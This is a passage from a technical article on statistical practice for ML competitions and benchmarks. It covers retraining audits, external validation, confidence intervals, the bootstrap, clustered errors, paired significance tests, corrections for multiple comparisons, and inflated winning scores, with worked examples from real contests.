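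The organisers do not explain what σ measures. If it is the standard deviation of the score across training runs, the difference between the submitted score and the re-run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or about 1.4σ, because both scores vary. An honest entry would then fail the audit about 16% of the time, and in a track with three honest finalists, at least one would fail about 40% of the time. If a team's last five uploads were separate training runs of one method and the best of them counted, its score would be too high on average, and the chance of failure would rise to about 25%. A band of ±2.8σ would reduce the failure rate of honest single runs to 5%, but it would also accept scores raised further by luck.

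It would be better to retrain each finalist several times and publish all the results. Pavão prefers to count the worst run and warns that averaging may favour unstable methods. But the average is the right estimate if the problem statement defines the quantity to be estimated as a method's average accuracy over training runs. The main obstacle is the computation required. The neural-interfaces rules limit scoring to 60 minutes on one GPU but do not limit training, so the organisers cannot know in advance how much computation their audit will need.

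The audit is only a plan so far. The scores on the contest's page are placeholders. The organisers present the contest as a NeurIPS 2026 competition, but it is not on NeurIPS's list of 16 accepted competitions.

A review of the top entries can miss a larger problem with a contest. The 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition, on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, drew 1,183 teams or participants and more than 8,000 submissions. Its *Final Leaderboard* reports that a jury reviewed the top entries and left their ranks unchanged. But the organisers admitted that they had not shuffled the test samples in one of the two tasks, so some teams exploited the likelihood that neighbouring samples came from the same person. Contestants who asked whether this was allowed had received contradictory answers. Lower scores were better in that task, and always predicting the average scored 1. Only three teams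 scored below 0.99. The organisers decided to award prizes for the two tasks separately and added $2,500 to the prize money. Retraining the models would not have revealed the problem, because a model that exploits the order of the samples does so again on the same file.

### Testing on outside data

Organisers need data from elsewhere to detect that kind of fault. The PANDA challenge drew 1,290 developers to build software that grades prostate cancer from biopsy images using the Gleason system, in which pathologists judge how abnormal the tissue looks. The organisers had 10,616 biopsies. Bulten and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, then ran a varied selection of the submitted algorithms on biopsies from other sources, which the developers had never seen.

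They measured agreement with specialist pathologists using quadratically weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades.

| Outside data | Biopsies | Agreement with specialists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 741 | 0.862 | 0.840–0.884 |
| Europe | 330 | 0.868 | 0.835–0.900 |

The numbers of biopsies come from a review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*. The European interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the American one, as expected from the sample sizes, since $\sqrt{741/330}\approx1.5$.

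This is much stronger evidence than a private leaderboard provides. The outside biopsies came from different patients and laboratories, and the specialists' reference grades followed different standards, so an algorithm that had learned one laboratory's way of preparing slides would probably have done worse. Bulten and colleagues conclude that the algorithms performed at the level of pathologists and deserve testing in prospective clinical trials. Because the figures describe the selected algorithms as a group, they show that several methods work on new patients, but not that the winner is better than the runner-up.

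### Whether rankings survive on new data

Hardt argues that the ranking of models often carries over to new data even when their scores do not. The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which image classifiers competed for about a decade. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old set generally did best on the new one. As Roelofs and colleagues point out, a new test set cannot show whether such a drop comes from overfitting or from differences between the old and new images. But the stable ranking makes severe overfitting unlikely, because it should have hurt the leading models most.

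A more demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. Its makers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that nobody should expect a score to hold elsewhere.

According to Hardt, this stability does not extend to language models. Contamination differs between models, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. Benchmarks now combine many tasks, and adding weak models to the comparison can reorder the strongest ones.

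The argument also gives little support to the order of finalists. The ImageNet models came from years of progress and were often several points apart, so new data had to favour one model heavily to reverse the order of a pair. Finalists are usually much closer, and they may have gained their lead on different kinds of case. In the wheat contest, re-scoring the same test images was enough to change the order.

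## Measuring the uncertainty of a score

Entry A got 86.0% on the hidden images. Its score would have been slightly different if the organisers had drawn other images, if other people had labelled them, or if the team had trained its system again. No single error bar covers all of these changes. Organisers should decide which ones matter for their claim, then vary those.

### What can change a score

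| What varies | Claim that depends on it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The program's answers, if it gives different ones each time | It scored higher on these cases | Run the same program again on the same cases |
| The people who label the cases | It scored higher on these cases | Have several people label the same cases, then rescore |
| The sample of test cases | It would score higher on new cases of the same kind | Use a standard error or a bootstrap over cases |
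| The patients, places or tasks that the cases come from | It would score higher for new patients, places or tasks | Redraw whole groups of cases |
| Training, including random seeds, training data and settings | The method would do better if its makers trained it again | Retrain several times |

A claim about why an entry won depends on all of these, because an ablation compares two scores that both vary.

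Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much several sources of randomness affect scores. They trained models on five tasks, mostly with images and text, and changed one source at a time over 200 runs. Redrawing the data caused the most variation. A network's random initial weights, often the only thing researchers vary, generally caused less than half as much variance. Searching for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) caused about as much as the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published result to the next.

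Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible at once. If five runs share one set of hyperparameters, averaging them does not remove the luck involved in choosing that set. Ideally, researchers would repeat the hyperparameter search for every run, but few have enough compute. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and varying everything else came close to this ideal with a fifty-first of the compute.

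### The interval for entry A

Entry A named 860 of 1,000 birds correctly, so its accuracy $\hat p$ is 0.86. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{1{,}000}}\approx0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 86.0 ± 2.15, or 83.8% to 88.2%. On three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula closely matched the variation they saw when they redrew the data.

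If the organisers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval from 83.8% to 88.2% would not necessarily contain 95% of future scores, because a score on 1,000 new images has its own sampling error and could easily differ from 86.0% by up to 3 points. Entry B's interval, 81.7% to 86.3%, overlaps with A's, but this does not settle which entry is better, because both were scored on the same images and only a paired comparison takes that into account.

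Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that beginners often confuse the quantities that can follow a "±" sign. For entry A, the standard deviation across images is 35 points, the standard error is 1.1 and the half-width of the 95% interval is 2.15. Krishnamachari recommends printing the 95% interval, and organisers should label it as a 95% interval.

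### The bootstrap

The formula above works for accuracy, but metrics such as balanced accuracy and F1 are not simple averages over cases. The bootstrap works for these too:

1. List the 1,000 images with the correct species and entry A's answer for each.
2. Draw 1,000 images from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
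3. Score the redrawn set with the official scoring code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 scores.
5. Sort the scores. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, and the remaining range is the 95% interval.

For entry A's accuracy, this gives almost the same interval as the formula. Pavão warns against dividing the spread of these scores by the square root of their number, as one would with independent measurements. The spread is already the standard error, and dividing it by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ would shrink entry A's margin from 2.15 points to 0.02.

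*Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante, 2024) applies the procedure to several real contests. In one, teams had to tell whether a tweet was for or against vaccines, and the score was the average F1 over those two classes. The best Spanish entry scored 0.809, with an interval from 0.773 to 0.844. The best Basque entry scored 0.573, with an interval from 0.503 to 0.640, almost twice as wide. The Basque test set had 312 tweets and the Spanish one 694, but the more important difference is that only 177 Basque tweets were for or against vaccines, compared with 499 Spanish ones.

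A bootstrap of the test cases only reuses answers that the entry has already given, so organisers can run it on a file of predictions, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary if the method were retrained. Suppose retraining entry A's method would produce systems whose true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the single score, as an estimate of the method's average accuracy, is then $\sqrt{1.1^2+1^2}\approx1.5$ points, and the interval is about ±2.9 points, whereas the bootstrap would still give ±2.15.

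### Small test sets

Many recent benchmarks for language models are small because good questions are expensive to write. AIME, a mathematics exam, has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can do machine-learning work, has 75 Kaggle competitions. The usual formula for a score's uncertainty relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation fails when there are few results.

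The Wilson interval is a recommended choice. It contains every accuracy $p$ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed at $p$ instead of at the observed score.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 right | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 right | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 860 of 1,000 right | 83.8% to 88.2% | 83.7% to 88.0% |

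In the first row the formula gives an impossible upper limit, and in the second it gives an interval of zero width after 20 questions. For entry A the choice of method makes no practical difference.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, including for F1, because 10,000 resamples of a small test set contain no more information than the test set itself. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The simulations drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so many were near the ends, where the usual formula is least reliable. For a system of middling accuracy, the usual intervals at 100 questions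 will have coverage closer to 95%.

### Cases that come in groups

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the same scores came from a medical competition in which each of 100 patients contributed ten images. If a patient has an unusual form of the disease, an entry may get most of that patient's images wrong. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results on two images of the same patient, and $m$ the number of images per patient. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would give the same precision, is

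$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{1{,}000}{1+9\times0.2}\approx357$$

for a correlation of 0.2. The standard error rises to 1.8 points and the interval widens from ±2.15 to about ±3.6 points.

Real patients differ in their number of images, and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Bowyer and colleagues give a formula for the clustered standard error that needs neither equal groups nor a known correlation. If $y_{i,t}$ is the result (0 or 1) on image $i$ of patient $t$, and $\bar y$ is the overall score,

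$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,t}-\bar y)(y_{j,t}-\bar y)}.$$

The sum adds a positive amount whenever an entry tends to get a patient's images all correct or all wrong. With groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.2, the sum gives the same 1.8 points.

To bootstrap the score, the organisers draw 100 patients with replacement instead of 1,000 images, and take all ten images of each patient they draw. If they draw a patient twice, that patient's images count twice. An ordinary bootstrap would draw the images individually and return the ±2.15 that assumes independence. Both grouped methods need a fair number of groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' small simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width.

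More images of the same patients help little. With 100 images each, the organisers would have 10,000 images but an effective sample of only 481, and the interval would still be about ±3.1 points. Photographing 1,000 patients once each would give a narrower interval. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research, where someone simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error, despite having only one independent run.

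*ArtifactArena* (2026) ranks AI models through matches between artifacts the models have built. Each pair of artifacts plays every random seed twice, once from each side, and both matches are affected by whatever that seed produces. The bootstrap therefore resamples seeds and keeps the two matches together as a group. A replay of the tournament on new seeds left 201 of 210 pairwise orderings unchanged. The replay used the same artifacts, so it tests the effect of luck in the matches but not whether a model would build an equally good artifact if asked again.

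The bird competition avoids the problem, at least for the population its organisers named, because its 1,000 sightings are a random sample of the whole season's. The plain formula therefore holds even if some contributors send many photographs. It would not hold if the organisers had picked 100 contributors and tested on everything those contributors sent.

Annotators create groups as well. Suppose five volunteers each label 200 of the images, and one of them regularly confuses two species of warbler. Correct answers on that volunteer's images will often count as wrong. Because the groups are so large, even a correlation of 0.01 between images with the same annotator would reduce the effective sample to about 330. Resampling only five volunteers would give a very unreliable interval, so it is better to have two people label each image and an expert settle the disagreements. If that is impractical,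 the organisers can do it for a random subset and publish how much each entry's score changes.

### Contests with several tasks

When a contest covers several tasks or datasets, the law of total variance separates the two sources of variation. If $X$ is the result on one case and $Y$ is the task it belongs to,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid Y)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[X\mid Y]).$$

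The first term is the average variance within a task, and the second is the variance of the average score from task to task. For a contest with $T$ tasks of $n$ cases each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nT}}.$$

If a competition has ten tasks with 1,000 cases each, an average accuracy of 86%, and a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks, the variation within tasks contributes a standard error of 0.33 points and the variation between tasks 3.2 points. Ten times as many cases per task would leave the total standard error almost unchanged, but twice as many tasks would cut it to about 2.2. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the organisers have to estimate the spread between tasks from only ten numbers. The interval is therefore about ±7 points for a claim about new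 tasks. For a claim about only these ten, the variation between tasks does not count and the interval is about ±0.65 points.

This explains Pavão's finding that ranks in two earlier contests, AutoML and AutoDL, depended more on the choice of datasets than on the cases within them. In both contests, one program had to learn many datasets without human help. The final phase of AutoDL had only ten datasets, although the largest had 289,803 test cases.

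### Running or training an entry again

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, even with settings that should prevent it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to this case. With $N$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)}.$$

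Suppose two models average 50% on 500 questions. Model C always solves the same 250 questions and fails the others, while model D has a 50% chance of solving each question. After one run, the standard error is 2.2 points for both. After ten runs, it is 0.7 points for D but still 2.2 for C, because repeating C's runs adds no information.

Wang found that in comparisons of two language models, the variation between answers to the same question is typically larger than the variation between questions, so repeated runs are worthwhile. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, 36 answers per task would have cut the error by about three quarters. This evidence comes only from tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

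Researchers commonly run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores. That spread leaves out the variation between questions, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on it. The spread would be enough for a fixed list of questions that matter in themselves, such as a driving theory test with published questions. Estimating the variance from a few total scores is also imprecise. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, the typical error was about 70%, compared with 3% when the variance was estimated from the individual answers. Some newer studies account for variation both between runs and between questions. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering on Korean policy reports, generates each system's answers three times and uses clustered standard errors.

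Retraining takes much more computation than re-running, so researchers often have only a few runs. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has had this problem for years. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked what researchers would have concluded from smaller samples. Most papers used three to five runs and compared median scores. Even with 50 runs, the median was quite uncertain, and the published order of one pair of algorithms was probably wrong.

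*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it varies less. It computes an interval by resampling the training runs separately within each game. Every resample includes all 26 games, so the interval reflects variation from retraining but not from the choice of games. With only three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026).

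For a handful of runs on one task, Krishnamachari recommends an interval based on Student's t distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. If five retrainings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the t interval for their average is ±1.2 points, compared with ±0.9 from the normal formula.

### Should the average, best or worst run count?

Organisers who run each finalist several times must decide which result goes on the leaderboard. Pavão uses the worst one to discourage unstable methods. In a contest on choosing algorithms for new datasets, Nguyen, Sun and colleagues (2022, *Meta-learning from Learning Curves Challenge*) also ranked teams by their worst run. They ran each final entry three times with the same seed, which penalised teams that had not fixed their own seeds.

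The worst run is a sensible choice if users will train a system once and cannot easily tell whether it came out badly. Suppose one method averages 86% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and another averages 85% with a standard deviation of 0.2. The worst of three runs will average 84.7% for the first method and 84.8% for the second, so this choice slightly favours the more stable method. A user who can retrain and check the result would prefer the first.

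Scoring an entry by the worst of its three runs also has technical weaknesses. The worst of three runs is about 30% more variable than their average. It also tends to get lower as the number of runs grows, so every entry must have the same number. If a team fixes all its seeds, its three runs are identical and don't measure stability, and the team could try many seeds and submit the one that scores best.

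Something like this may have happened by accident in a 2017 contest on choosing the best algorithm for a problem, where the organisers scored each entry on a single split of the data. According to *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), they later ran the winner with 1,500 seeds on one group of problems, and only 0.466% of the seeds, or about seven, did as well as the official run. The organisers had picked a group on which the winner did particularly well, so some luck was likely, but not this much.

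Averaging an entry's score over several runs estimates what a typical run will achieve. The AutoDL organisers chose this method because their score depended on running time, which they could not reproduce exactly. Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022), in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, report that they ran the top six entries nine times and the others three times. They also found that some entries crashed only occasionally on certain datasets, which a single run could have missed. Yagoubi and colleagues also ran each final entry several times and published the means and standard deviations.

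Pavão warns about averaging. With many entrants, an unstable method is more likely than a stable one to come first by luck because its average over three runs varies more, although instability does not raise its expected average. Averaging over more runs reduces this advantage.

Reporting the best run is hardest to defend. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers had reported the maximum score over training or over several runs, while others reported the final score. CURL appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, partly because CURL's developers reported this kind of maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result. Reporting the best run also favours teams that make more attempts. For five of the contests that Nava-Muñoz and colleagues analysed, the data contain only each team's best submission, so the intervals are built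 around scores that are probably a little too high.

Reporting the best run makes sense when a user can recognise success and discard the failures. Wang's example is a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. The same applies to a program that searches for mathematical proofs, if a proof checker can reject the wrong ones.

The rules of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015), a contest on hospital staff schedules, test reproducibility and performance separately. The organisers first repeat each finalist's runs with the seed that the team submitted, and replace any finalist whose results they cannot reproduce. They then run the finalists ten times on each problem with random seeds, and the team with the lowest average rank wins. This achieves what Nguyen and colleagues wanted from the worst-run rule, and a team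 gains nothing in the final by submitting a lucky seed.

The bird competition compares finished systems, so the organisers do not need to retrain anything. If a program gives different answers to the same photograph, they should run it several times and average the results, because the average estimates the $p_A$ defined in the problem statement.

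## Testing whether one entry beats another

Under the bird competition's rules, entry B shares the prize with entry A unless a paired test finds a significant difference between them at the 5% level. The null hypothesis is that the two entries are equally accurate on the whole population. The p-value is the probability that a random test set would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the p-value is below 0.05.

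### Why the comparison must be paired

The textbook test for two proportions assumes that each entry was scored on a separate set of 1,000 images. With an average accuracy of 0.85, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2\times0.85\times0.15/1{,}000}\approx0.016$. The gap of 0.02 is 1.25 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.21.

But A and B answered the same images. A blurred photograph is hard for both, so their scores tend to rise and fall together from one test set to the next, and much of that variation cancels out of the gap. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by using only the images on which exactly one entry is right. If the entries are equally accurate, each of those images is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With $b=60$ images for A and $c=40$ for B, the test statistic is

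$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{20^2}{100}=4,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.046. McNemar's test has two other common versions. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, because counts are whole numbers and the $\chi^2$ curve is smooth. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly.

| Test | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test of two proportions | 0.21 | A and B tie |
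| McNemar's test | 0.046 | A wins |
| McNemar's test with continuity correction | 0.057 | A and B tie |
| Exact McNemar's test | 0.057 | A and B tie |

The organisers of the bird competition promised a paired test in their problem statement but didn't say which one, so they could now defend giving A either the whole prize or half of it. They should have named the test before the competition opened.

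The exact version is the safer choice. If two equally accurate entries disagree on 100 images, a split of 60 to 40 or wider occurs 5.7% of the time, so the uncorrected test, which counts that split as significant, finds a false difference slightly more often than its 5% level allows. The exact test requires a split of at least 61 to 39, which occurs 3.5% of the time. Under the exact test, A and B share the prize. If A had correctly classified one of the images that both got wrong, the p-value would have been 0.046 and A would have won. A single image can decide the result under any threshold, but organisers who fixed theirs in advance can show that they did not choose it to suit a team.

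### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

The 95% confidence intervals of A and B overlap, but this does not show that the entries tie. Intervals of this width overlap unless the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, about 4.4 points. A gap of about 3.1 points is already significant in an unpaired test, because independent errors partly cancel. If the entries disagree on 10% of the images, a gap of only about 2 points is significant in a paired test, so any gap between 2 and 4.4 points would be significant despite the overlap.

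In the contest on vaccine tweets that Nava-Muñoz and colleagues analysed, the best Spanish run had an interval from 0.773 to 0.844, and the best run of the next team, MultiAztertest, had one from 0.699 to 0.781. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference, 0.021 to 0.115, excludes zero.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially and interprets the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The overlap is a good reason not to announce that AI has won, but it is weak evidence of parity, since intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. A paired comparison on recent questions would be better, but the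 institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

### The paired bootstrap and the permutation test

McNemar's test works only if each answer is right or wrong and the score is the share of right answers, so it does not work for F1, balanced accuracy, correlations or AUC (the probability that a system gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one). If the score is an average error per case, such as mean absolute error, and there are many cases, a paired t-test on the differences between the two entries' errors on each case is enough. For the other metrics, organisers can use one of two resampling methods.

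The paired bootstrap applies the ordinary bootstrap to the gap between two entries' scores. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (Bestgen, 2022) describes it for language-processing systems. In each redraw, organisers score both entries on the same drawn cases and record the gap. The spread of several thousand such gaps gives a confidence interval for the true gap. Drawing cases separately for each entry would lose the benefit of pairing.

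The permutation test simulates the null hypothesis directly. If two entries are equally good, it should not matter which of them gave which answer.

1. Record the observed gap.
2. For each case, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the two entries' answers.
3. Rescore both entries and record the gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

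For accuracy, the permutation test gives the same result as the exact McNemar test, apart from small random variation. The bootstrap also provides an interval for the gap between two entries' scores, so organisers can use the permutation test to decide ties and the bootstrap to report the size of the lead. If the cases come in groups, such as several images per patient, organisers must swap or redraw whole groups in both methods.

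There are several ways to get a p-value from the bootstrap. The organisers of the neural-interfaces competition give theirs on the *Leaderboard* page. If $\Delta^{(b)}$ is the gap in draw $b$, then

$$p=2\min\left(\Pr_b[\Delta^{(b)}\le0],\ \Pr_b[\Delta^{(b)}\ge0]\right).$$

B ties or beats A in about 2.5% of draws, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.05. With 10,000 draws, the estimated p-value would usually fall between 0.044 and 0.056, so the prize could depend on the random seed. Organisers should fix the seed in advance and use an exact test if one exists.

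Nava-Muñoz and colleagues instead count how often the bootstrap gap is more than twice the observed gap, because the bootstrap gaps centre on the observed gap rather than zero. This counts gaps in only one direction, so the p-value is about half the two-sided one. They test whether the top entry is better than each lower one after seeing which entry is on top. When two entries are equally good, one nearly always comes out ahead by chance, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would find the leader better about 10% of the time. Organisers who learn the direction from the leaderboard should use a two-sided test.

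### Contests with many datasets

When a contest covers many datasets and the question is which of two entries would do better on others like them, each dataset counts as one case. The usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Organisers subtract entry B's score from entry A's on each dataset, rank these gaps by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the datasets where A leads. If the gaps are −2, −1, 4 and 5 points, A's total is 3 + 4 = 7 out of 10. One huge gap cannot dominate the total, because only its rank counts. The test assumes that the gaps are symmetric around their median, which researchers seldom check.

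The Friedman test is the usual choice for three or more entries. It ranks the entries within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, pairwise tests follow. The Friedman and Wilcoxon tests both need a reasonable number of datasets. With only five, an entry that wins on every dataset still gets a two-sided Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0625, so that test cannot find a significant difference at the 5% level.

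### Making several tests at once

The bird organisers also need to know whether the entries in third and fourth place, C and D, tie with A. If all three rivals were as accurate as A, three tests at the 5% level could produce at least one false separation up to 15% of the time. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. Holm's correction keeps the risk at 5% for the whole set:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
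2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.
3. Go down the list and stop at the first result of 0.05 or more. That comparison and all later ones count as ties.

| Rival | Images right | Only A right | Only rival right | Exact p-value | Multiplier | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 830 | 70 | 40 | 0.0055 | 3 | 0.016 |
| C | 835 | 65 | 40 | 0.019 | 2 | 0.038 |
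| B | 840 | 60 | 40 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.057 |

Under Holm's method, entry A beats C and D and ties with B. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by three, which would raise C's above 0.05 and give C a share of the prize. Both methods limit the chance of making any false finding, but Holm's always separates at least as many entries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits only the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant.

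Any correction for multiple comparisons makes ties more likely. In the EXIST 2021 contest on detecting sexism in social media posts, Nava-Muñoz and colleagues compared the top ten English entries. The winner tied with five of the other nine before correction and with all nine after any of the three corrections they tried. If tied entries share the prize, a correction can reduce the winner's share, so the rules should say which one applies.

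The rules should also specify which comparisons count. If the bird organisers tested A against all 99 rivals, Bonferroni would multiply D's p-value by 99, and D would also tie with A. Holm's correction would change little if the other 96 entries were far behind, because the large multipliers would apply to their tiny p-values and B, C and D would keep the multipliers in the table. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of entries would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.00001, but with 10,000 bootstrap draws the smallest non-zero p-value is 0.0002.

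In the Basque part of the vaccine contest, Nava-Muñoz and colleagues compared five runs, which makes ten pairs. They corrected for multiple comparisons separately for each run against those ranked below it. With Holm's method, seven of the ten differences were significant. Applying Holm to all ten p-values together leaves five.

Bestgen does not apply this correction to confidence intervals, arguing that they express uncertainty about an estimate and are not tests. That is reasonable for readers who want to know how large a single gap might be. But organisers who award a prize because an interval excludes zero are running a significance test and need the correction.

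### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all 100 entries in a competition have a true accuracy of 85% and make their errors independently. On 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of 1.13 points, and the best of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. The expected winning score is therefore about 87.8%, even though no entry is better than 85%. If each pair of entries disagrees on as many images as A and B do, the expected winning score falls to about 86.8%, because similar entries tend to score high or low together.

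Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, derive the exact distribution for independent entries of equal accuracy. If $P_z$ is the probability that one entry makes at most $z$ errors, the probability that the best of $m$ entries makes at most $z$ errors is

$$1-(1-P_z)^m.$$

They calculate the expected winning score for entries with a true accuracy of 90%:

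| Entries | Test cases | Expected winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% |

Having ten times as many entries raises the expected winning score by only 0.4 points, while using a test set one third the size raises it by 1.2. For 1,000 entries and 3,000 cases, Møllersen and Holsbø also simulated entries that agree with one another about as much as ImageNet models do, which lowered the expected winning score from 91.7% to 91.4%. It fell to 91.0% when they also spread the true accuracies evenly between 87.5% and 90%.

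This inflation matters when people use the winning score to estimate future performance or as the standard for new methods. In the example with 3,000 cases, a new method with a true accuracy of 91.05% is better than every entry, but it would reach the expected winning score only about 10% of the time. The inflation does not make the contest unfair, since equally good teams have the same chance of being lucky.

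Møllersen and Holsbø also estimated the inflation in real contests. A 2024 Kaggle contest on predicting obesity risk had 3,498 teams and 13,840 test cases, and the winner scored 0.9116. They first simulated repeats of the contest in which each team's true accuracy equalled its leaderboard score. The best simulated score averaged 0.9159, above the real winner's, so the top leaderboard scores were probably too high to be true accuracies. They then lowered the maximum true accuracy so that the best simulated score averaged 0.9116, matching the real winner's. That maximum was 0.9062, and 1,134 teams had scored above it.

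The inflation of about half a point depends on how strongly the entries agree. The simulation used a correlation of 0.36 between any two entries, based on the ImageNet models, whereas the correlation between A and B is about 0.6. Kaggle teams often build on the same public notebooks, so the winner's true performance may be closer to its score. The estimate for a 2020 melanoma detection contest is even less reliable. It lowers the winning AUC from 0.9490 to 0.8975, but it treats the entries as independent, which exaggerates the effect of luck.

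Luck doesn't explain every high score. In a contest to diagnose cassava leaf diseases, with 3,752 teams and about 15,000 test images, the winner scored 0.9132, and only the top three teams' scores fell within the 95% interval around that score. When Møllersen and Holsbø ran the same simulation without lowering any accuracies, the simulated best score averaged the same as the real one, so they found no sign of inflation.

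The most direct remedy is to score the winner again on new cases, as the PANDA organisers did with a selection of their algorithms. To estimate how many corrections to expect from entry A, the bird scheme should test A on another random sample of sightings and report that score next to its winning score.

### A published protocol and a statistical tie

The neural-interfaces organisers published their protocol in advance. For each pair of teams, they redraw the test data 10,000 times and compute the p-value from the formula given earlier. After the competition, they apply Holm's correction to all "prize-relevant comparisons". The public leaderboard ranks teams by score and marks adjacent teams as statistically indistinguishable if their uncorrected p-value is above 0.05. It also shows the share of bootstrap draws in which each team stays in the top one, three or five.

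The protocol uses and names the right kind of test, but the organisers do not list which comparisons are relevant to a prize, and Holm's multipliers depend on the number of comparisons. The leaderboard uses uncorrected p-values and the final analysis uses corrected ones, so two teams may differ significantly on the leaderboard but tie in the final analysis. The organisers could avoid a dispute by stating on the leaderboard which p-values decide the prize.

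Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won that season by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. In earlier seasons they had led by much more:

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Significant? |
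|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
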